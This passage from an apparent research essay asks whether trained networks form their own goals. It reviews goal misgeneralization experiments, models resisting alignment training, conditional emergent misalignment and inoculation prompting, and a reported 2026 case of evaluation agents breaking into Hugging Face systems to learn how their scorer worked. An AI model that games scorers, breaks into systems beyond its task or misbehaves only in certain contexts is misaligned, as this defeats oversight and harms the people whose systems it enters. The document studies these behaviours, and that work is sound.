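A variable learning rate could help. Suppose a network assigns a label a probability of 1, and the label then becomes wrong. The network needs seven examples to bring the probability below one half if each example moves it a tenth of the way towards the correct value, but only two if each moves it halfway. The faster network would also overreact to a single mistaken label. A network that learned quickly after a swap and slowly at other times would avoid much of this trade-off.

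An outside program could produce the same effect by raising the learning rate whenever errors became frequent. The result therefore supports letting the learning rate respond to circumstances more than it supports the idea that the network has to need something. The correct labels also come from outside the network. If someone froze the weights, the learning rate would have no effect, and the network would go on using the old labels after the next swap.

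In *Need is All You Need*, Man and colleagues object that earlier homeostatic simulations, including Di Paolo's, had their regulation imposed from outside. Their design partly avoids this problem because the network's classifications affect the machinery that produces them. But the researchers chose what those effects would be, so the objection that the homeostat's norms are its designer's also applies to their network.

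*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* models a different kind of learner on Ashby's two loops. It starts from the Hopfield network, which stores patterns as resting states and recalls them from incomplete or noisy versions. The weights of a classic Hopfield network are fixed after storage, and recall breaks down when the number of patterns exceeds about 14 per cent of the number of units.

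The new system adjusts continuously while its input resembles a memory it already has, and opens a new memory only after a large, persistent rise in error. The error has to rise above a high threshold to trigger this, and fall below a lower one before the system returns to ordinary adjustment. If the thresholds were 0.8 and 0.3, an error that fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.7 would not open a new memory. With a single threshold at 0.6, the same fluctuations could trigger repeated changes.

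When the homeostat adapts to a second environment, it loses the settings that suited the first. The associative memory freezes what it has stored, so later inputs cannot overwrite it, and merges memories that have become redundant. In experiments on synthetic data, it retained old memories and settled on a suitable number of them without having that number set in advance. It did not recall individual items more accurately than strong alternatives. Its slow loop monitors error, which keeps recall within bounds but does not give the system a need like hunger.

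### Needs that act through learning

A regulated variable inside an agent lets correction continue without a trainer. After Di Paolo swapped his robot's sensors, he could leave it alone and its connections would still change. If an external program trained the same connections, somebody would have to keep that program running. A drawback of the internal variable is that changes to the agent itself can bring it back into range, as when a neuron returns to its normal activity because it has stopped responding to the sensors.

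The variable's location is not enough to predict what would happen if the connections were frozen. In Ackley and Littman's agents, an internal variable can influence behaviour in two ways. Low energy can lower the evaluation network's rating, which changes what the agent learns. It is also an input to the action network, so it can make the agent turn towards a plant immediately. Freezing the weights stops the evaluation network from affecting behaviour, but an agent whose action network responds to low energy can still correct a shortage of food.

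If the action network ignores energy, the frozen agent may still eat, but only because it approaches every plant it sees, whether it has full energy or is close to starving. Changing its energy reading while keeping the surroundings the same would distinguish it from an agent whose action network uses energy. Finding an energy gauge inside the agent would not be enough to tell which kind it is.

All of these agents have a place for an internal criterion because their builders included one. Battle chose the minimum level of light, and Di Paolo made plasticity depend on activity. Evolution found the weights of Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks, so nobody specified those agents' preferences, but the researchers had connected the network's output to learning. In Powers's theory, an organism can acquire new reference values during its life, but none of these simulations shows that gradient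 descent would build an internal criterion in a network that did not start with a place for one.

These systems are also much smaller than a language model. Each agent in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world has 84 weights across its two networks, and the robot's search changed four numbers. A researcher can see how an agent evaluates a plant by reading a few weights in a known place. In a language model with billions of weights, no component is labelled as the evaluation network, and the same weights may contribute to many behaviours. The simulated agents also have no representation of the process that changes them, so none could behave well during training to protect a different goal.

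## Experiments and observations on trained networks

Unlike the simulated agents, most trained networks have no component designed to hold an internal criterion. Researchers have to infer what such a network regulates, if anything, from its behaviour in new conditions, the explanations it generates for that behaviour, or measurements of its internal activity. These kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions.

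### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the same kind of fault as Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical agent, which sought red objects after training had rewarded it for reaching doors. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates each level, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to the wall that ends the level.

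The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened consistently across ten training runs with different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

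An agent with a copy of the training target would have gone to the coin. The result therefore suggests that the network has a different setpoint, such as the right-hand end of the level. But in levels built with an end wall the agent could pass through, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. A system that regulated its distance from the wall would have stopped there or come back, so this test makes the setpoint less clear. The agent was more like a ship's autopilot that holds a heading and has no stopping place. A simpler rule, to run right and jump over obstacles, would also fit. A level that began with a long detour to the left could help distinguish these explanations.

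Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the start or in the middle, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. In a typical level with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going. The same training process, with the coin as its target, therefore produced one component that assigned high value to the wall and another that moved right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

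When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often in the tests. This resembles the homeostat with the occasionally reversed connection, where only settings that suited both environments lasted. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level may also have been slightly sensitive to it. They missed it a little less often than an agent that could not see the coin and so reached it only by accident.

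Exceptions had less effect in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The mice continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner first will usually come close to cheese only a few squares away, so the old goal still works nearly as well and the exceptions teach the network little. By contrast, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level earns nothing.

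The clearest sign of steering comes from a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the picture of its collected keys in the corner of the screen. Attraction to anything that looks like a key would explain this behavior, while a habit of moving in one direction would not. By the definition used here, such an attraction is a learned goal.

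*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeats the keys-and-chests experiment, among others, and checks whether the agents had become incompetent. In the levels that separated the two goals, the mouse could reach at most three chests, so it had no use for a fourth key. The scores for collecting keys mirrored those for the real goal. The paper concludes that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue keys, which training had never rewarded for their own sake.

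Langosco and colleagues also propose a calculation for telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It estimates the probability that a path came from an agent trying to reach some destination rather than from a device following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for a policy that always went to where the goal had been during training, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. They also say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching internally.

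### Goals left over from earlier training

The CoinRun agents had a single training target, but developers usually train a large model in several stages with different targets. A later stage might replace the goal from an earlier one or leave it in place. Brown and Young studied this with 108 maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained twelve agents to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each on a second kind. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. They then froze the agents and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, recording which object it reached first.

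The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in their training required this. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent and used the scores to predict held-out choices. They correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often for about 90 per cent of the pairs. Agents were still attracted to features from the first stage after the second, even when the second object lacked them.

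To explain this, Brown and Young describe each agent with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape. An object's value, v, is roughly the sum of the numbers for its features. In their model, training on an object changes these numbers in proportion to:

(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v))

Here σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) is the probability that the agent goes to the object rather than to nothing, and τ is a constant that reflects how much randomness remains in the agent's choices. The expression is positive when v is below 1/τ, zero when v equals 1/τ, and negative when v is above it. In the model, training is therefore a regulator whose variable is v, the value of the current object, and whose setpoint is 1/τ.

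A simplified example shows the feature values this regulator leaves after two stages of training. Let 1/τ be 4, let all features be equally easy to learn, and let each feature's value start at 0. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each, so the object's value reaches 4. The second stage uses a black cross, which already has a value of 2 because of its shape. Training adds the remaining 2 by raising "black" and "cross" by 1 each. The agent ends with 2 for red, 1 for black and 3 for cross. The black cross is worth 4, as the second stage requires, but the red cross is now worth 5. Given a choice between them, the agent would choose the red cross, its old goal, about 73 per cent of the time.

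The example reproduces three of the patterns in the experiments. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Compared with training on the black cross alone, cross ends up more valuable and black less valuable, because the shape already accounted for most of the black cross's value. If the second-stage mazes had also contained a red cross as an unrewarded distractor, training would have lowered the value of red.

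In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect another. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

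The experiment favours a setpoint in the network that mixes the present training target with earlier ones. The evidence is weaker than the number of agents suggests, because all of the agents had the same network design and Brown and Young trained each combination only once. An agent may also reach its old object first because it recognises that object more easily, rather than because it prefers it.

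The design of the network and the choice of objects seem to matter too. The agents generally followed shape more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward for reaching a yellow line does not determine which choice is correct, so either is a reasonable extension of the training target.

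### Whether a language model springs back

An old goal that survives later training might persist on its own, or something might restore it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue for something close to restoration. They compare language models to springs, reporting that the models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses far more text than the later ones.

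One experiment trained a model on a set of examples in thirds, saving a copy after each third. It then collected answers from each copy and trained the earlier copy on the later one's answers (going forward) and the later copy on the earlier one's (going back). Going back was easier, as measured by training loss. For one version of Llama 2, the loss was about 0.16 going back and 0.20 going forward. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though sometimes only slightly, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721.

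The two directions use different texts, however, which could explain the result. If the earlier copy's answers are more predictable, any model will have a lower loss on them. It would be fairer to compare how many examples each copy needed before it behaved like the other.

Ji and colleagues also trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews wrote the most positive reviews at first, but they changed fastest under the negative training and ended up less positive than the others. The decline was rapid at first and then slowed. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers to questions. In larger models, and in models with more pretraining, the initial decline was faster and the later decline slower. Ji and colleagues interpret the rapid phase as a return to pretraining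 behaviour and the slow phase as resistance to leaving it.

Their theory gives the spring comparison a mathematical form:

F ∝ |D| × ΔD_KL

F is the elastic force, |D| is the amount of data in a training set, and ΔD_KL is the change in the divergence between the model and that data after a disturbance. If F is the same for both training sets and the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the other, the disturbance will change the model's fit to the pretraining set by a thousandth as much as its fit to the other set. The derivation assumes a particular statistical form for the data and a model trained on all the sets together, but developers train real models on one set after another.

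Unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released, a fine-tuned language model keeps the same weights until somebody trains it again. In these experiments, the models moved back because the researchers trained them on opposite examples. The frozen model therefore has no setpoint that pulls it towards its pretraining behaviour. At most, pretraining may have left a preferred resting point that shows up during further training.

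To test for a setpoint, researchers would have to start models on both sides of it and then give them training that favours neither side. Suppose a pretrained model writes positive reviews half the time. Researchers could train one copy up to 90 per cent and another down to 10, then train both on cookery books. If both copies returned towards 50 per cent, pretraining would have left something like a setpoint. If they stayed near 90 and 10, the earlier training would be easy to reverse but would not reverse on its own. In the film-review experiments, the model started above the possible setpoint and further training pushed it downwards, so both explanations predict the fall.

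The final scores also fit the spring comparison poorly, because the most positively trained models dropped below the others. If every model returned to the same point at a rate proportional to its distance from that point, the one that started highest would fall fastest but would never drop below the others. Perhaps the extra training had taught the most positively trained models to distinguish positive from negative reviews more sharply, so that a few negative examples were enough to reverse their behaviour.

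*Value Drifts* (2025) gives a reason to expect simple persistence. It tracks how the stances that language models express change during post-training. The first stage, in which models imitate example answers, set the stances, and the next, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed them very little. The paper attributes this to the data, since the two answers in a typical pair express similar values. If both answers to a question about working hours favour a shorter week but one is clearer, training on the pair rewards clarity and does not push the stance either way. Training did override the earlier stances when the pairs were built to differ much more in values. A value can therefore survive a whole stage of training without anything defending it, much as a homeostat's settings stay the same while its magnets are at 40 degrees.

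### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Later training can also change a model's behaviour in ordinary conditions and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Adding harmless examples to the training data seemed to prevent it, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that this may only confine the problem to certain contexts.

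Researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it sometimes gave them when the questions mentioned the sea. Its answers were misaligned 8.7 per cent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry.

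The difference was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4 per cent even when up to 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent for models trained with 20 per cent insecure code and 25 per cent for those trained with 90 per cent. They also trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. These models passed the ordinary tests but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained something related to code.

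Ashby's suggestion about hormones is a useful comparison, because it also involves a simple signal that switches a system between two complicated patterns of behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that particular features of a prompt can bring out. But a hostile answer to one question does not show that such a character has goals, in the sense that the model would return to a particular outcome if someone obstructed it. A large collection of habits tied to different contexts would produce the same answers, so the results can be explained without a setpoint in the network.

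These models behaved worst when the prompt resembled their training data, because they had learned to behave badly on that data. This is close to the reverse of deceptive alignment.

Researchers have tried to limit the spread of bad behaviour through inoculation prompting. They add a sentence to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour or permits it, such as one saying that cheating on a coding test is allowed, and leave it out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that the sentence brings the model's starting behaviour closer to the examples, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt the bad behaviour in general.

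Suppose a model that chooses between secure and insecure code is trained on insecure examples. With the usual loss, each example pushes it towards insecure code with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to insecure code. If p is 1 per cent, the push is 0.99. If a sentence requesting insecure code raises p to 60 per cent, the push falls to 0.40. Part of the remaining change may also depend on the sentence, so that the model learns to write insecure code when someone asks for it.

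Dubiński and colleagues confirmed on three datasets that inoculation prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But the added sentence then triggered such answers, as did harmless sentences of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The triggering was weaker, but did not disappear, when the model itself had written the training examples or when the examples included written reasoning.

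In these experiments, training rewarded the same answers with or without the added sentence, but the trained models behaved differently, so the training target alone does not determine what generalizes. Both papers on inoculation used training by imitation, so it is unclear how well their results carry over to reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used inoculation prompts in its production reinforcement learning. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who in 2025 found misalignment in particular contexts after later training from human feedback.

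### Rewards in the prompt

Language models that use rewards written into their prompts roughly resemble the greenhouse network that followed a number on a screen. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in (7 − 8/8) × 4. The model made 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. Its weights never changed, but each new prompt contained its earlier attempts and their rewards.

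GPT-4.1 also supplied the rewards. Under a different prompt, it rated each step of an attempt from 0 to 3, according to how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. A separate program checked the solutions, but the model solving the puzzles never received the results. After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90 per cent of the puzzles at least once. Independent attempts solved only 49 per cent, even though the researchers used the checking program to pick the best one.

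More attempts and more variety explain only part of the improvement. Performance was worse without the rewards and when the prompt included only the last three attempts. Asking the model for something different each time, without rewards, did much worse than the full method. In another test, the model wrote summaries of scientific papers published after its training data ended, so it could not have seen them in training. The overlap with the real summaries kept rising over 200 attempts, while picking the best of many independent attempts soon stopped helping.

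A frozen language model can therefore contain a loop that uses reward to correct the model's behaviour, like the recurrent network on the two-armed bandit. The setpoint comes from outside, as in the last of the four possible locations. However, the rewards in these prompts were not the signal that trained the model. The prompts labelled each number "Reward" and included an instruction either to try something new or to improve on the most highly rewarded attempts. The most successful versions all included such an instruction.

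Following instructions could therefore account for much of the result. A model that did whatever its user asked would use the rewards here and ignore them elsewhere. To test this, researchers could call the number "temperature", without saying whether high or low was better. They could also ask for a good solution while giving higher rewards to bad ones. A model that pursued reward would then produce bad solutions despite the request. Without a conflict between the request and the reward, the experiment does little to settle whether training makes networks pursue reward.

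### Measurements inside the network

The model's behaviour shows that rewards in the prompt affect its next attempt, but not how they do so. To investigate this, Song and colleagues examined 2,048 attention heads in another model, Qwen3-32B. An attention head is a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. The researchers gave the model's creative writing a reward of either 1 (low) or 10 (high). Of the heads, 597 showed a statistically significant relation to the reward, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Some attended more to the highly rewarded texts and others more to the poorly rewarded ones. This is only a correlation, so if the highly rewarded texts were also better written, a head could be responding to the quality of the writing rather than to the reward.

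Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, went further by changing a model's internal activity. They gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt and interpreted its activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features closely matched temporal-difference errors, the differences between what a learner expected and what happened. Altering these features also changed the model's calculation of errors and expected values, so the features were part of the calculation.

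The model had learned only to predict the next token, and nobody had designed a place for an error signal. Yet training had produced part of a slow loop, one that compares outcomes with expectations while the weights stay fixed. In the simulated agents, the builders had supplied that part. But the model's errors concern rewards in the problem it is currently reading. They could come from a model with no goal beyond continuing the text correctly, since predicting the choices of a player who learns from reward requires some representation of what that player has learned.

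Training a model towards a target can also change its internal evaluations. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the activity of language models that reflects whether they are "on the right track". In one experiment, researchers trained 50 models, each to choose a particular word from a list of four or five. The loss depended only on the choice. The preferred word had the highest internal value in 21 per cent of trials before training, about what chance would give, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. When they trained ten other models to avoid a word, the share of trials in which that word had the lowest value rose from 21.9 to 27.3 per cent.

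This gives some support to the idea that a network acquires an evaluation of its own from a target that only scores its behaviour, but the effect is partial. The researchers trained the models to choose the preferred word every time, yet another word had the highest internal value in almost two-thirds of trials. The paper also describes the change as greater confidence after choosing the preferred word, and confidence that an answer is right differs from wanting to produce it. Using preferred words in programming tasks also sometimes made the models explain their code less, which is easier to understand as an effect of confidence than as pursuit of the word.

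Internal measurements can also reveal a change that ordinary tests miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of programming tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers on the paper's main test. But a feature that the paper associates with a "toxic persona" was more active in this model than in a comparable one without the training. The feature was less active than in openly misaligned models. The paper suggests that it might give an early warning.

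Like the models that misbehaved only in response to questions about fish or code, this one could pass a standard test after training had changed it. An active feature still doesn't show that the model steers towards anything. The feature may represent a kind of character without making the model act like that character, as it must when the model reads a novel with an unpleasant narrator. Researchers could test this by raising the feature's activity further to see whether the model's behaviour changes, then blocking that behaviour in a task with several steps to see whether the model finds another way to the same result.

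### Reasons that agents state

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers another source of evidence about their goals. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that their main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

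This looks like a network that steers by whatever it believes will determine its score. But an agent would have the same interest in the scorer if it had learned to complete assigned tasks and took a passing score as proof of completion, or if it had often benefited during training from finding out how a program would check its work. The agents' stated reasoning helps show which outcome they were considering at the time, but it is weaker evidence about whether the score was their final goal or a means to something else.

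Training can shape a network's written reasoning, as it can the rest of its output. An agent may write a reason that resembles explanations in its training data while other calculations determine what it does. A test could avoid relying on agents' explanations by separating the score from the task. Agents would choose between completing a task properly for no credit and receiving full credit for work they knew to be unfinished. Their choice would show whether they steered towards the task or the score under those conditions.
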